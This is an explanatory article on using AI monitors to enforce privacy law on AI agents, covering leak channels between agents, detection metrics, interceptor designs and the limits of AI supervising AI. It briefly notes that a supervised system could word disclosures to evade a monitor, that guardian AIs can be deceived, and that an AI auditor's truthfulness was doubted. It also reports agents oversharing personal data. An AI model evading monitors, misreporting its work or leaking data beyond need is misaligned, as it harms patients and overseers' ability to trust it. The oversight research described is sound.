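# Using one AI system to enforce privacy rules on another, and the limits of AI supervising AI

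## What it means for one AI to enforce privacy rules on another

Organisations give AI systems access to medical files, bank records and staff data. One way to enforce privacy rules on such a system is to have a second AI system, the monitor, read what it takes in, stores or sends out. The monitor can raise an alarm, or mask or delete part of the text. Monitors are often built on language models too, because personal details appear in free text and can be worded in ways that nobody could list in advance.

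*AgentLeak* (El Yagoubi, Badu-Marfo and Al Mallah, 2026) audited healthcare workflows in which several AI agents, programs that use a language model to plan and carry out tasks, worked together. In one hospital example, a scheduling agent asked a verification agent to check something and included the patient's complete medical record in the request. The scheduling agent then produced a clean appointment confirmation that would have passed any review. Scheduling requires only a name and some appointment preferences, not a diagnosis history or a Social Security number.

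The monitor here has to read the request between the agents, detect that most of the record does not belong in it, and act before the verification agent receives it. Reading only the confirmation would not reveal the problem.

Four parties are involved: the patient, whom the data is about; the two agents, which together form the supervised system; the monitor, which watches them; and the hospital, which is the organisation responsible. Article 4 of the EU's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) defines personal data as "any information relating to an identified or identifiable natural ...", so even an appointment time is personal data once it is tied to a patient. The GDPR calls the hospital the controller, which according to ISW Legal's *Chapter 1 · General Provisions* "decides the why and how of processing". A vendor that runs the agents on the hospital's behalf is a processor. Legal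 duties fall on these organisations and not on either AI.

### Detecting, redacting and deleting

Detection does not change the data. The monitor marks the request as a probable violation and alerts a person, or it signals the software carrying the message to hold it back. If the alarm is false, someone dismisses it and the hospital has lost a little time. But if the alarm comes after the message is delivered, it does not remove the record from the verification agent's context or logs.

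In redaction, the monitor deletes an identifier, meaning a piece of text that points to a person, or replaces it with a placeholder. In OpenAI's example for Privacy Filter, a small model it released for this job, the filter replaces Maya Chen's name, email address and phone number with labels in an email she signed. If the hospital still has the patient's intact file and only the message has changed, no information is lost, and a table matching placeholders to names would let the hospital restore the message too. If the monitor overwrote the only copy, the hospital can't recover the original wording or correct a mistake. The filter appears to have made a mistake in OpenAI's example by also masking a product's launch date, which isn't anyone's private information, so a reader of the masked email can no longer tell when the launch is.

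Outsiders can sometimes reverse a redaction as well, which is called re-identification. Even with the name removed, a rare diagnosis and an admission date may be enough to identify a patient. The University of Cambridge's *GDPR* glossary uses the word anonymisation only for data that "you could never trace" back to the living person. That is a much stricter standard than masking names, and OpenAI states that Privacy Filter is not an anonymisation tool.

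Deletion deserves the most caution of the three. Once the monitor has deleted a record and the backups have expired, nobody can restore it, and wrongly deleting an allergy note could harm the patient the rule was meant to protect. If the monitor instead quarantines suspect records for a while, people have time to catch such errors.

### Where an AI system holds personal data

A deletion is only as good as its reach, and a single conversation can leave copies in several places. The EDPB's *AI Privacy Risks & Mitigations* (2025), an expert report for the European Data Protection Board, follows the data through systems built on language models. Five places matter for a monitor:

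- The prompt and context are the text the model is working on at the moment, such as a user's question or the request that reached the verification agent. This copy is short-lived unless some other part of the system saves it.
- Retrieved documents come from a knowledge base that the system searches for passages relevant to a query. Masking a passage in the context leaves the stored document untouched, so the next search can bring the same details back.
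- Memory lets an agent carry information forward. Short-term memory covers the current interaction, and long-term memory stores preferences and past interactions across sessions. A diagnosis saved there could surface weeks later in an unrelated task.
- Logs record queries and responses so that engineers can find errors, and they may hold personal data long after the task is over. *LLM-enabled Applications Require System-Level Threat Monitoring* (2026) therefore calls for continuous checks on how much of the logs redaction covers, periodic scans of caches, and audits of who opens the logs.
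- Trained weights are the numbers that training adjusts inside the model. Providers may add logged conversations to a later training set, often after filtering them, and a model can memorise some of what it trains on.

Personal data is harder to erase from a model's weights than from a log, where the relevant line can be deleted, because a memorised phone number has no single location in the model. Engineers have to attempt machine unlearning, which means changing the trained model so that it behaves as if it had never seen the data. The EDPB report also warns of long-term vulnerabilities when an operator shuts down a system without properly erasing its data.

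The paths that data takes through a system are called channels. El Yagoubi and colleagues distinguish seven: final outputs, messages between agents, what an agent sends to a tool, what the tool returns, shared memory, logs, and files or records the agents produce. In their tests, messages between agents leaked data far more often than final outputs did.

### When a disclosure breaks a rule

A monitor that blocked every diagnosis would be useless in a hospital, where staff have to share diagnoses all day. The usual way to tell proper disclosures from improper ones is a theory called contextual integrity. *Security and Privacy in Agentic AI* (2026) explains that, under this theory, a disclosure is proper if it fits the norms of the setting where the person first gave the information. For example, a patient's diagnosis may go to the treating doctor, but sending it to an agent that only books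 rooms would break those norms.

El Yagoubi and colleagues turned this into something a program can check. Each of their 1,000 test scenarios has a vault of sensitive fields and a smaller allowed set, which contains the fields the task requires. A leak occurs when a vault field outside the allowed set appears in a channel, word for word or in paraphrase. Two experts in the relevant profession rated every field, and a field entered the allowed set only if both thought it at least probably necessary. In the median scenario, the supervised system holds 29 sensitive fields and may pass on 3. Half the scenarios involve no attacker.

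Agents in real use do not come with an allowed set that two experts have agreed on. According to *Security and Privacy in Agentic AI*, the main strain on the theory is that the relevant norms are hard to identify in advance, because an agent may operate in many contexts at once and turn one instruction into actions across several services. Researchers disagree about whether to revise, supplement or replace the theory. Many still build on it, including the workshop participants behind Google Research's *Open and Emergent Problems in Agentic Privacy and Security*, published in October 2026.

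An agent's success at a task also doesn't show that it followed the norms. *PrivacyFlow* (2026) tested agents on multi-step tasks, and most leaks occurred on steps that the agent completed successfully while sharing more than the recipients were authorised to know.

### Counting a monitor's errors

A monitor can miss something it should have caught, or flag something harmless. Suppose a batch of messages contains 100 identifiers. The monitor catches 95 and raises 10 false alarms, so it flags 105 items.

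Recall is the share of the real identifiers that it caught: 95/100, or 95%. Precision is the share of its flags that deserved flagging: 95/105, or about 90.5%. The F1 score combines the two as their harmonic mean,

F1 = 2 × precision × recall / (precision + recall),

which comes to about 92.7% here.

Neither recall nor precision means much alone. When El Yagoubi and colleagues searched 1,000 test passages only for unique markers they had planted in the data, precision was 100% but recall was 8%. Adding a language model judge and checks for known formats raised recall to 93.4% and lowered precision to 95.2%.

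F1 also gives false alarms and misses the same weight. A hospital would probably give misses more, because a miss discloses something about a patient, while a false alarm only hides a harmless word. High recall on single identifiers can still leave many records with at least one miss. If a record contains ten identifiers and misses are independent, a monitor with 95% recall catches all ten only about 60% of the time.

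### From compliance rules to agent monitors

The proposal to have machines enforce privacy rules predates today's chatbots. In early 2020, a researcher at the University of Maryland, Baltimore County, described in The Conversation how a group there was translating privacy laws into a form that software can reason with. The group extracted the terms that a law defines precisely, sorted the rules into permissions, obligations, prohibitions and dispensations (optional provisions), and recorded the cross-references between passages. It stored the results in a knowledge graph, a network of concepts and their relations, which compliance software could consult. The researcher suggested that regulators could use such tools to monitor a company's data audit trails.

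The article acknowledges that lawmakers often leave rules ambiguous on purpose, which makes them hard to turn into the specific instructions that software needs. A knowledge graph can encode the rule that a scheduler must not receive a diagnosis, but something else has to recognise when free text such as "her next round of chemo" reveals one.

Language models are much better at that kind of recognition, and developers use them as guard models, which screen the text going into or coming out of another model. Meta's LlamaGuard is one, and NVIDIA's NeMo Guardrails is a toolkit that enforces policies on the same inputs and outputs. OpenAI (2025) used an earlier version of Privacy Filter to mask personal information in training data. A guard on the final output would have correctly allowed the hospital's confirmation, but it would not have checked the request behind it. El Yagoubi and colleagues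 found that none of the defences they reviewed intercepted messages between agents or writes to memory.

Newer monitors run inside the agent's workflow. *Confuse the Model, Control the Flow* (2026) describes a design in which an interceptor catches the agent's tool calls, the commands by which an agent acts on other software. A language model then receives the protected records and the exact content the agent proposes to write or send, and answers only SAFE or BLOCKED. Content fails the check if it reveals, paraphrases, summarises, confirms or even denies anything in a protected record.

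In the hospital example, that rule would block the medical history. It would also block the patient's name if the name came from a protected record, and the agent couldn't book an appointment without it. To address this, the design gives a blocked agent guidance to request access through a dedicated function instead of trying the same message again. *PrivacyFlow* applies the control even earlier, during planning, so that the system evaluates who will receive which information before the agent acts.

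Vendors see a market for guardian AIs, which monitor other AI agents. Begeek's *Agents IA : la bataille de la surveillance commence* (2026) attributes the demand to agents acting too fast for people to follow. It adds that guardian AIs can themselves be deceived, so ordinary security tools remain indispensable.

### Two questions about any such monitor

To judge how well the monitor works, a hospital would want to know what share of improper disclosures it catches and in which channels, how many false alarms it raises, and whether the data it deletes is really gone. Common benchmarks are not yet available. Rijo (2026), in *MLCommons catalogues 25 privacy risks posed by AI agents*, reports that the MLCommons consortium has drafted a list of risks and aims to have benchmarks based on it in 2027.

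The other question is what limits apply to any AI that supervises another, however well it is built. This question belongs to scalable oversight, the search for methods that let a weaker supervisor, human or AI, reliably supervise a more capable AI. Privacy monitors are often the weaker party, if only because a monitor that reads everything has to be cheap to run. The default judge in *AgentLeak* had 7 billion parameters, and one of the models it checked had 70 billion. The judge still missed only 7.4% of leaks in testing, presumably because finding a diagnosis in a short passage is easier than coordinating a patient's care. That advantage might shrink if the supervised system could word a disclosure so that the judge overlooked it.

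Investigators have already had to rely on AI supervision without a good way to verify it. In *How reliably can AI audit AI?*, Hall and Thompson (2026) describe the evaluation group METR's investigation of the Hugging Face incident, a hack that involved a swarm of AI agents. The agents left about 1,300 transcripts, many of them millions of tokens long (a token is a word or part of one). METR's small team could not read them all, so it spent roughly $400,000 having AI do much of the reading. The investigators still had doubts about whether that AI had truthfully reported what the agents did.

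## Deciding which privacy duties a machine can check

Before the hospital turns on a monitor, someone has to write down what it should check. The duties come from privacy law, but most are worded in ways that software can't apply directly. Software can check a few by looking for a pattern in the text or a date in a record. Many depend on what the task requires, and some need a legal judgement on which competent lawyers could disagree.

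Article 5 of the GDPR sets out its main principles. Purpose limitation means that an organisation must collect personal data for a stated purpose and not reuse it in ways incompatible with that purpose. Data minimisation means that the data must be "adequate, relevant and limited to what is necessary" for the purpose, as quoted in Better Regulation's *Article 5 Principles relating to processing of personal data*. Storage limitation, which the University of Glasgow's *GDPR Principles* also lists, forbids keeping data longer than the purpose requires. Article 17 gives people a right to have their data erased in certain cases, and Article 25 requires organisations to build the principles into a system's design and default settings. Most of these rules depend on what is necessary, which software can't simply look up.

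### Rules that reduce to a pattern or a date

The Safe Harbor method in HIPAA, the US health privacy law, is one of the easiest privacy rules for a machine to apply. It lets an organisation treat records as de-identified once it has removed 18 types of identifier, including names, phone numbers, email addresses, Social Security numbers, medical record numbers and any date about the patient more precise than a year. A program can recognise a phone number by its format and shorten "14 March 2026" to "2026" without knowing anything about the patient.

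Even the listed types need some care. The last four digits of a Social Security number also count, according to the Network for Public Health Law (2020). The National Law Review's *HIPAA De-Identification Guidance* describes a patient born in 1910 who received care in 2010. Safe Harbor generally permits years, but these two together reveal an age of about 100, and the method requires ages over 89 to appear only as "90 or above". The birth year must therefore become "on or before 1920". A monitor can do this arithmetic if someone has set it up to compare fields as well as inspect each one separately.

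The eighteenth type is a catch-all for any other unique identifying number, characteristic or code. Hunton Privacy Blog's *HHS Publishes Guidance on How to De-Identify Protected Health Information* (2012) reports two examples from the US health department, a bar code in a patient's record and the occupation "current President of State University". The bar code has a format, even if only one hospital uses it, but the job title has none, so to catch it the monitor needs information showing that only one person holds the job. Safe Harbor also fails if the organisation has "actual knowledge" that what remains could identify someone. HHS's *Guidance on De-identification of Protected Health Information* (2012) treats this condition separately, and a monitor can't check it by scanning the text because it depends on what the hospital's staff know.

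Retention rules look simpler still, since a program only has to compare dates. Take people who ask for an insurance quote or apply for a mortgage online but never become customers. Ireland's privacy regulator, the Data Protection Commission (DPC), objected to financial firms keeping their details for six years. According to the Data Protection Commission's *DPC Annual Report 2025* (2026), the country's revised Consumer Protection Code sets the period at 12 months instead. The route from the law to a check then has three steps:

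1. Article 5 says that a firm may keep data no longer than the purpose requires.
2. The code sets 12 months for an enquiry that did not produce a customer.
3. The monitor flags a record if its type is "enquiry", the person has no contract with the firm, and the last contact was more than 12 months ago.

The third step is incomplete. "Last contact" is a guess at when the 12 months start, and the day the quote expired would be just as defensible. Someone who gave up on a mortgage but later bought car insurance from the same firm may or may not count as a customer, depending on how the term is read. If an applicant is suing over a refusal, the firm may need the record for its defence. An adviser's note that "Mrs Byrne rang about the mortgage again" has no record type, so the condition doesn't check it. The DPC also describes the 12 months as a period for which firms must keep the data, so deleting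 it too early could be a breach as well, but the condition only detects records kept too long.

The retention limit itself matters more than any of these gaps. A firm with 1,000 failed enquiries a month would hold about 72,000 such records under a six-year limit and 12,000 under a 12-month one. A monitor set to six years would have reported no violations. People decided that six years was disproportionate, which they could not have determined by comparing dates. Whoever configures the monitor should therefore record the source and date of each limit, because the law can change. In September 2026, campaigners were still fighting proposed EU changes, arguing in The Irish Times' *Artificial intelligence data ‘land grab’ looms amid proposed digital changes* (2026) that the proposals put AI firms' interests above citizens' rights.

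### Rules that depend on the task

HIPAA's counterpart to data minimisation, the minimum necessary standard, requires reasonable efforts to limit health information to what is needed for the purpose. It does not apply when a care provider requests the information for treatment. Sending a medical history to a billing clerk can therefore break the rule even if a surgeon could receive the same history for treatment. A monitor can't distinguish these cases from the text alone, so it also needs information about who will receive the history and why.

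Purpose limitation requires even more context, because the monitor also needs information about why the organisation collected the data. Software can store that purpose as a label on each record and block uses that don't match. But the GDPR permits new uses that are compatible with the original purpose, and someone has to decide which uses are compatible.

Irish school admissions show how a minimisation rule can work as a check. During 2025 the Data Protection Commission dealt with primary schools that asked parents for a lot of information before offering a place. Some of it was special category data, which covers health, religion and other information that the GDPR protects more strictly. Some schools said they had used standard templates in their administration software, which may have added the questions without anyone intending it.

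To test for this, a school first has to state its purpose at that stage, which is to handle an application, and list the fields that purpose requires. These might be the child's name, date of birth and address, and a parent's contact details. The monitor can then flag any other field that is filled in before the family has accepted a place. Better still, the software could hide those fields until then, so that the school doesn't receive the data early. This is roughly what Article 25 means by protection by default.

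The check would have caught the template's extra questions, but not a parent's mention of a child's epilepsy in a permitted comments box. It could also flag a lawful question, since a school with a special class for autistic pupils may need to see a diagnosis before it offers a place. Article 5 requires data to be adequate as well as limited, but the check tests only for excess.

The Data Protection Commission's *Principles of Data Protection* says that organisations should process personal data only if they could not reasonably achieve the purpose by other means. A monitor that works from a list of fields does not test this, because the purpose and the means were settled before the list was applied. El Yagoubi and colleagues likewise relied on human experts to judge whether the data was necessary in their test scenarios.

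### Rules that need a legal judgement

The GDPR requires a legal basis for every use of personal data. If the basis is consent, software can at least check that the hospital has recorded it and that the patient has not withdrawn it. AI companies often rely on "legitimate interests" instead, which requires a written assessment. The Data Protection Commission's *Responsible Artificial Intelligence Innovation* (2026) defines this as an assessment of what interest the organisation or a third party has and whether the processing is necessary for it. The assessment then weighs that interest against the interests and rights of the people affected, with particular attention to children, but the system's data does not determine how much weight each side should get.

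Erasure requests raise similar problems. A person can ask for erasure when, for example, the organisation no longer needs the data. Article 17 also has exemptions, including for freedom of expression, legal duties to keep records and the defence of legal claims. If a patient who may sue over an operation asks the hospital to delete the surgical notes, a monitor could find every copy, but a lawyer would need to decide whether the hospital may keep them.

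A naive check can also identify the wrong breach. McCann FitzGerald's *DPC Annual Report 2024* describes a case in which a multinational technology company kept an email address after an erasure request. A monitor would probably have reported a violation of Article 17, but the DPC's reprimand cited two parts of Article 13, which require an organisation to tell people its purposes, its legal basis and the interests it relies on.

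For duties like these, the monitor can check that somebody made a decision, but not whether it was right. Arthur Cox's *The Data Protection Commission's 2025 Annual Report* relays the regulator's advice that an organisation relying on an exemption when someone asks to see their own data should document its reasoning and list what it withheld or redacted, with references to the legislation. If the hospital did the same for erasure requests, a monitor could flag any refusal that lacked a reason, a legal reference or a responsible person's name.

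### What a privacy exam measures

Language models know a good deal of privacy law, which is a possible reason to let the monitor make legal judgements too. *Can We Trust AI to Govern AI?* (Witherspoon, Aye and Hao, 2025) tested that knowledge by having ten models answer 369 multiple-choice questions without reference materials. The questions came from sample exams for four professional certificates, which cover US privacy law, privacy management, privacy technology and AI governance.

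Gemini 2.5 Pro scored highest, with 340 correct answers (92.1%), and GPT-5 had 337. The exam body keeps its scoring formula secret, but a score of about 85% is generally thought to guarantee a pass. The smallest model, Llama 3 with 8 billion parameters, scored only 65.3%, which matters here because monitors are often small models too. Scores were also lower on some topics close to a monitor's work. The best model answered 20 of 25 questions correctly on limits to how companies collect and use data, and no model got more than 11 of 14 on state privacy laws.

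These results are good evidence that large models can recall and apply the rules when given a clearly defined problem. Newer models would presumably do better, and so might a monitor with the relevant statute in its prompt. But none of the exams was on European law, and the prompt wrongly listed the GDPR among US privacy laws.

The bigger difficulty is the exam's format, in which each question states the relevant facts and offers four answers, one of which is the best. A monitor has to find the facts itself, often across several documents, and notice that they raise a legal question. Most of the messages it reads will contain no violation, so its false alarms matter a great deal, but an exam in which every item poses a problem doesn't measure them. The right answer may also be unsettled. When a hospital weighs its interest in training a model against its patients' privacy, the regulator may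 disagree with the hospital's conclusion years later.

Witherspoon and colleagues accept that the exams don't cover all the work and judgement of a privacy professional, and they suggest using models for discrete tasks such as drafting policies and running risk checks. They also report a correlation of only 0.24 between scores on the management and technology exams, and infer that managing a privacy programme is a somewhat distinct skill. But the scores in their appendix give a correlation of about 0.87, so that inference looks unreliable.

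### What the Irish regulator finds

Ireland's Data Protection Commission (DPC) is the lead GDPR regulator for many large technology companies because their European headquarters are in Ireland. According to its September 2026 report on AI supervision, the DPC dealt with companies on about 180 AI products and services from 2021 to 2025, and most of these engagements ended in recommendations (Data Protection Commission, 2026). The concerns that stood out were companies' use of legitimate interests to justify training AI on personal data and their transparency with people about this training.

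Woollacott (2026) reports in *Ireland's DPC reports a 'significant' increase in AI-related engagements* that transparency issues came up in 72% of the supervision team's decisions. Some companies had reasons for saying little, such as a fear that fraudsters who knew about a detection system would evade it. The DPC holds that telling people afterwards does not make up for failing to tell them before the processing starts. A machine could check part of that by comparing the date of a notice with the date processing began. It is harder to test whether users can find the notice and whether it addresses them.

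Leaks could be common despite the 72% figure, because the DPC's supervisors often review products before launch and work largely from documents. They are therefore more likely to see a vague notice than a diagnosis passing between two agents. Even so, the figure suggests that a company with an excellent monitor on its outputs could still have most of the regulator's objections to answer.

Some of the Data Protection Commission's (DPC's) interventions produced rules that software can apply. When LinkedIn planned to train AI models on its members' data, the DPC raised concerns, and LinkedIn narrowed the types of data and the time period it would use. It also improved its measures to exclude users under 18 and added filters for sensitive material, including trade union content. A monitor can test for all of these to some degree. However, the DPC states that it has not approved LinkedIn's training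 or found it compliant, and it required the company to report on how well the safeguards work.

A more recent case concerns AI agents that users connect to their email and direct messages. The other people in those conversations probably don't know that an agent is reading what they wrote. In its *DPC statement on AI agents, other personalised intelligence tools* (2026), issued on 4 December, the Data Protection Commission (DPC) says several companies had planned to train models on such messages and have now committed not to. The DPC made the legal judgement, which leaves a monitor to check the fairly simple rule that no text from a private message may enter a training set. The monitor can do this using the source label on each message, unless an agent has summarised the message in a file without that label.

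### Who is liable when the monitor fails

Under Article 5(2) of the GDPR, as quoted by the University of Glasgow, the controller, here the hospital, must be "responsible for, and be able to demonstrate, compliance". A monitor is one way the hospital tries to comply, and it can't pay a fine or compensate a patient. The hospital chose the monitor, set its alarm threshold and decided which duties it wouldn't check. If tests showed that the monitor would miss 5% of identifiers, the hospital knew this when it relied on the monitor.

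The hospital isn't liable for everything the monitor misses. In a December 2023 ruling on a hack of Bulgaria's tax agency, the EU's Court of Justice held that a breach does not by itself prove that security was inadequate. But the controller must prove that its measures were appropriate. Under Article 82, a controller avoids paying damages only if it proves that it was in no way responsible for the event that caused the harm. A contract might let the hospital recover money from the monitor's vendor, but it wouldn't stop a patient from claiming damages from the hospital. The monitor can also add to the hospital's duties, because it processes personal data too.

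An organisation's response to a failure also matters. In December 2025, an Irish court confirmed fines of €125,000 that the Data Protection Commission had imposed on the City of Dublin Education and Training Board over a data breach the board reported in 2018. The case did not involve an AI monitor. The regulator found that the board had failed to put appropriate security in place, had unduly delayed reporting the breach, and had not told the people affected when directed to. The GDPR generally gives an organisation 72 hours to notify the regulator after becoming aware of a breach. A monitor's log could help the hospital show that it acted in time, but it could equally be used as evidence against the hospital if it contains an alarm that nobody read for three weeks.

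## Choosing where the monitor looks

Once the hospital has its rules, it has to decide where in the workflow the monitor will apply them. In the scheduling example, the monitor could screen the patient's record before the scheduling agent receives it, read the request to the verification agent, or read the confirmation at the end. It could also check what the agents send to outside tools or save to memory, and what the system writes to its logs. Every check takes time, but a monitor can't catch a leak in a channel it doesn't read.

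### How much an output check misses

El Yagoubi and colleagues published AgentLeak in February 2026. They divided its 1,000 scenarios equally among healthcare, finance, law and corporate work, and ran each scenario on five models. Each run included one attempt by a single agent and one by two agents, in which a coordinator delegated part of the task to a worker. They excluded 21 runs that timed out or left incomplete records, which left 4,979. They measured only three of the seven channels at this scale.

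Single agents leaked private information in 43.2% of their final outputs. Dividing the work between two agents lowered that to 27.2%, but shared memory leaked in 46.7% of runs and messages between the agents in 68.8%. The share of runs with a leak in any of the three channels rose to 68.9%.

In 2,076 of the paper's 4,979 runs (41.7%), the output was clean but a message or the memory leaked. The paper's headline result presents this figure as the share of violations that output checks miss, but it is a share of all runs. About 3,430 runs leaked somewhere, so an output check would have passed roughly 60% of the runs that contained a leak. Better output filtering doesn't prevent internal leaks. In a separate test without attackers, an output filter cut leaks in final outputs from 48% to 1% but left the internal rate at 31%.

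AgentLeak counts a leak even if both agents belong to the same hospital and no outsider sees the message. El Yagoubi and colleagues describe this as a breach of data minimisation, which is not necessarily a breach of confidentiality. The 68.8% figure therefore doesn't measure how often strangers obtain medical records, although each unnecessary copy gives an attacker another place to find the data.

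The five models also date from 2024: OpenAI's GPT-4o and GPT-4o mini, Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Sonnet, Meta's Llama 3.3 70B and Mistral Large. Messages leaked data in 28.1% of Claude's runs and 96.2% of Mistral's. *When Agents Talk, Secrets Travel* (Ogundoyin and Ikram, 2026) reused 485 of the scenarios with some newer models and with teams of four to ten agents. Protected data reached at least one of the added agents in 57–66% of scenarios with GPT-5-mini, but in 9–12% with Gemini 3.7 Flash. The software that coordinates the agents mattered even more. With the same model, leakage ranged from 0.3% under Google's Agent Development Kit to 43.4% under AutoGen. A hospital can't assume that AgentLeak's rates apply to its own system, but it has good reason to measure leakage in its internal channels.

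### Checking what goes in and what comes out

A filter on incoming text can prevent leaks in every later channel, because an agent can't repeat a detail it never received. If the filter runs on the hospital's own computers, the AI vendor doesn't receive the detail either. But the filter has to act before the agents have worked out what they need, so it may remove something necessary, such as the patient's name for a scheduling agent. It also misses anything that arrives by another route, such as a document the agent retrieves during the task, unless the hospital filters those documents too.

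A check on the final output catches a diagnosis in the appointment confirmation, wherever the diagnosis came from. Some developers prefer this check because it needs to run only once per reply. *AgentDoG 1.5* (2026) places its guard just before the reply because long tasks can involve dozens or hundreds of tool calls, and checking each one would slow the agent down. The guard also receives the history of those calls, so it could detect that the agent emailed a diagnosis to the wrong person ten steps earlier, but it would be too late to stop the email.

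### Checking tool calls, messages and memory

Tool calls often carry data out of the organisation. Suppose a user asks about the weather near their oncologist at Memorial Sloan Kettering, a cancer centre in New York. The agent may send the weather service the centre's full name and address, when "New York" would be enough. Li and Xu (2026), in *ToolMinimize*, gave three models 20 everyday tasks of this kind, and 81–88% of the resulting tool calls contained unnecessary private details. Explicitly telling the models to share less reduced the rate to 36–76%.

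The software intercepts each call and rewrites it, for example by replacing an address with the city. Its basic version uses fixed rules and recognised only 43.5% of direct identifiers such as phone numbers and email addresses. Adding a program that recognises names raised this to 73.9%. On 20 harmless inputs, it raised four false alarms and made two unnecessary changes. Rewriting can also break the task. In a test of 20 tasks, four map requests failed because the software had removed an address needed for the map.

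A hospital that can't check every tool might start with those that accept free text. *ToolPrivacyBench* (2026) notes that excessive sharing often concentrates in ticketing systems, notifications, shared notes and handoffs between teams.

Checking messages between agents would catch the medical record in the scheduling agent's request. Messages also have a named recipient, so the monitor can apply a rule about who may receive what. A tool call usually names only the tool, so the monitor has to guess who will eventually read the data. The monitor needs to read the whole exchange, because *Loose Lips* (2026) found that agents leaked more as their conversations went on. Ogundoyin and Ikram found that when one agent asked another to confirm a particular value, 25.9% of those turns disclosed protected data, compared with less than 3% for every other kind of turn.

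Checking what an agent is about to save to memory keeps private information, such as a diagnosis, out of later tasks. It can also catch leaks that move to memory when a monitor blocks messages. The check is therefore useful even though it would have identified no additional runs in AgentLeak, where every run that leaked in memory also leaked in a message or the output.

A detector may work much worse in one channel than in another. For identifiers with a recognisable format, Ogundoyin and Ikram's detector initially had a recall of 85.3% in messages, but only 40.5% in memory writes and 39.2% in the data sent to tools. Tool calls and memory often store a value in its own field, presumably without the surrounding words that help a detector recognise it.

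### What happens when a monitor intervenes

El Yagoubi and colleagues also built an interceptor, which masked protected fields in messages and memory writes before they reached their destination. In tests on 120 scenarios, internal leakage fell from 31.5% to 2.4%, but leaks in final outputs stayed at about 8%. Task success fell from 78.6% to 73.9%, mostly in scenarios where the agents had a legitimate need to share data.

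This was a favourable case because the interceptor worked from each scenario's list of protected fields and the fields each channel could carry. It didn't have to infer a diagnosis from "her next round of chemo" or judge whether the recipient needed to know it. A hospital could supply such a list for the structured fields in its patient database, but not for everything a doctor might write in a note.

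Ogundoyin and Ikram's monitor had to find the protected values itself. In 405 scenarios not used to tune it, the share of these values accessible to unauthorised recipients fell from 96.7% to 29.25%. This is a share of individual values, while AgentLeak reports a share of runs, so the two results aren't directly comparable. The monitor failed mainly because it didn't detect protected values, which accounted for 95.5% of the remaining leaks. It did worst on details it had to recognise by their meaning, such as diagnoses and legal strategies, and 55.7% of those still leaked.

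A monitor that considered the recipient when deciding whether to mask a detected value preserved 94.1% of permitted disclosures, while a version that masked every detected value preserved 20.5%. The size of this advantage is uncertain because only 10 of the 405 scenarios contained anything the agents could legitimately disclose.

### Logs and reasoning traces

Reading the logs afterwards doesn't slow the agents down, and it can reveal patterns across weeks of work. But it can't stop a disclosure, and the logs themselves leak data. In smaller samples of 100 scenarios per model, El Yagoubi and colleagues found that agents sent unnecessary data to tools in 62–86% of scenarios, and that logs leaked even more often. Even logs of routine tool calls can be revealing. *How Much Can Tool Calls Reveal About You?* (2026) uses invented users to study how to infer personal profiles from these logs, and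 recommends keeping them for less time and limiting how far anyone can link them.

It is therefore safer to redact logs as the system writes them, or to record less. *Persona Guardrail* (2026) describes a guard whose routine metrics include its decisions and delays but not the raw prompts and responses.

Logs leak so much partly because they can include reasoning traces, the intermediate steps that many models write out before answering. In *Leaky Thoughts*, Green, Gubri and colleagues (2025) gave models a user's profile and asked for particular details in situations such as booking a restaurant. They told the models to use placeholders instead of real values in their reasoning, but the eight reasoning models still included private data in 19–78% of their traces. Often a model wrote down the user's age while deciding whether to disclose it, so the age could appear in the trace even if the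 model refused to share it.

*Red-Teaming a Sovereign LLM, Its Reasoning and Its Training Stages* (2026) found the same problem with records about other people. Protected information appeared only in the reasoning in 3–49% of complete replies, depending on the model. With reasoning switched on, the share of Qwen3 8B's answers that leaked fell from 55% to 42%, but 65% of its replies now leaked in either the answer or the reasoning. Telling models not to repeat personal data in their reasoning made no significant difference.

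A reasoning trace does little harm if nobody else can read it, but it may end up in a log. It may also leak into the answer, which happened in 5.55% of Green and colleagues' tests. When they masked the private data in the trace before the model wrote its answer, the answers' privacy improved by an average of 3.13 percentage points, but their usefulness fell by 8.13 points. For most systems, restricting who can see the traces is probably better. A monitor can check traces only if the model writes out its reasoning, which may become less common.

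### What the checks cost in delay

The delay depends mostly on how the monitor checks the text and how often. *Autonomous Topology Mutation* (2026) timed a pattern-matching memory guard, while *StepGuard* (2026) timed a language model that inspects every tool call. The measurements below come from different hardware and tasks, so only the large differences are informative.

| Type of check | Delay per check | Source |
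|---|---|---|
| Pattern matching on memory | about 0.24 ms | *Autonomous Topology Mutation* |
| Fixed rules on tool calls | 1.77 ms (median) | Li and Xu |
| Name recognition on tool calls | a further 26 ms | Li and Xu |
| Guard built for production use | under 100 ms in 90% of cases | *Persona Guardrail* |
| Language model inspecting tool calls | about 600 ms | *StepGuard* |
| Language model judging whether each detail is necessary | about 800 ms | Li and Xu |

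A 600 ms delay is tolerable once, before the final reply, but it adds up when the monitor checks every tool call. *StepGuard*'s test tasks averaged 4.22 tool calls, so the checks added about 2.5 seconds per task, or 7% of the total time. An agent that makes 100 calls in sequence would spend a minute waiting for the monitor. Checking messages between agents also adds repeated delays, because the monitor has to approve each message before delivery. A filter on incoming text runs once per prompt or document.

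A sensible compromise is to run fast rules on every tool call, message and memory write, and to use a language model only to check free text that is about to reach someone new. The rules will miss paraphrases, so the hospital should choose carefully which channels rely on them alone.

### Keeping the data away from the system

All of these checks except the filter on incoming text let the supervised system have the data and are meant to control how it uses that data. The hospital could instead withhold from the system whatever the user isn't entitled to see. Thornton, Pritom and colleagues (2026) designed this kind of control in *Privacy Conductor* for an assistant that answers questions from an organisation's documents.

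A simple program, the gate, decides which documents the assistant receives, and the assistant can't open any itself. Each document's label gives its sensitivity and lists the roles that may read it. The gate compares the label with the user's role and, for documents about a person, checks that the user has an authorised relationship with that person. The gate never reads the user's question, so a nurse who isn't assigned to a patient can't get that patient's chart through the assistant, however the nurse words the request.

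Thornton and colleagues tested every combination of 24 users and 105 synthetic documents, and the gate followed its policy in all 2,520 cases. A correctly built program of this kind should do so, and the result mainly shows that any errors must come from the labels. When language models wrote the labels instead of a person, every configuration made the policy worse. Depending on the model, the gate released documents in 9–64 cases where the original policy refused access, and withheld them in 26–100 cases where the original policy allowed it.

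The models were fairly good at judging how sensitive a document was, getting 78–86% right. They were much less reliable at listing who could read it, and the worst matched the human list for only 23% of documents. One person's labels served as the standard, so some of these errors may be reasonable disagreements. But the models were also inconsistent, and between 13 and 124 access decisions changed when they labelled the same documents five times. A chart's text doesn't determine which nurses may read it, so the hospital has to decide.

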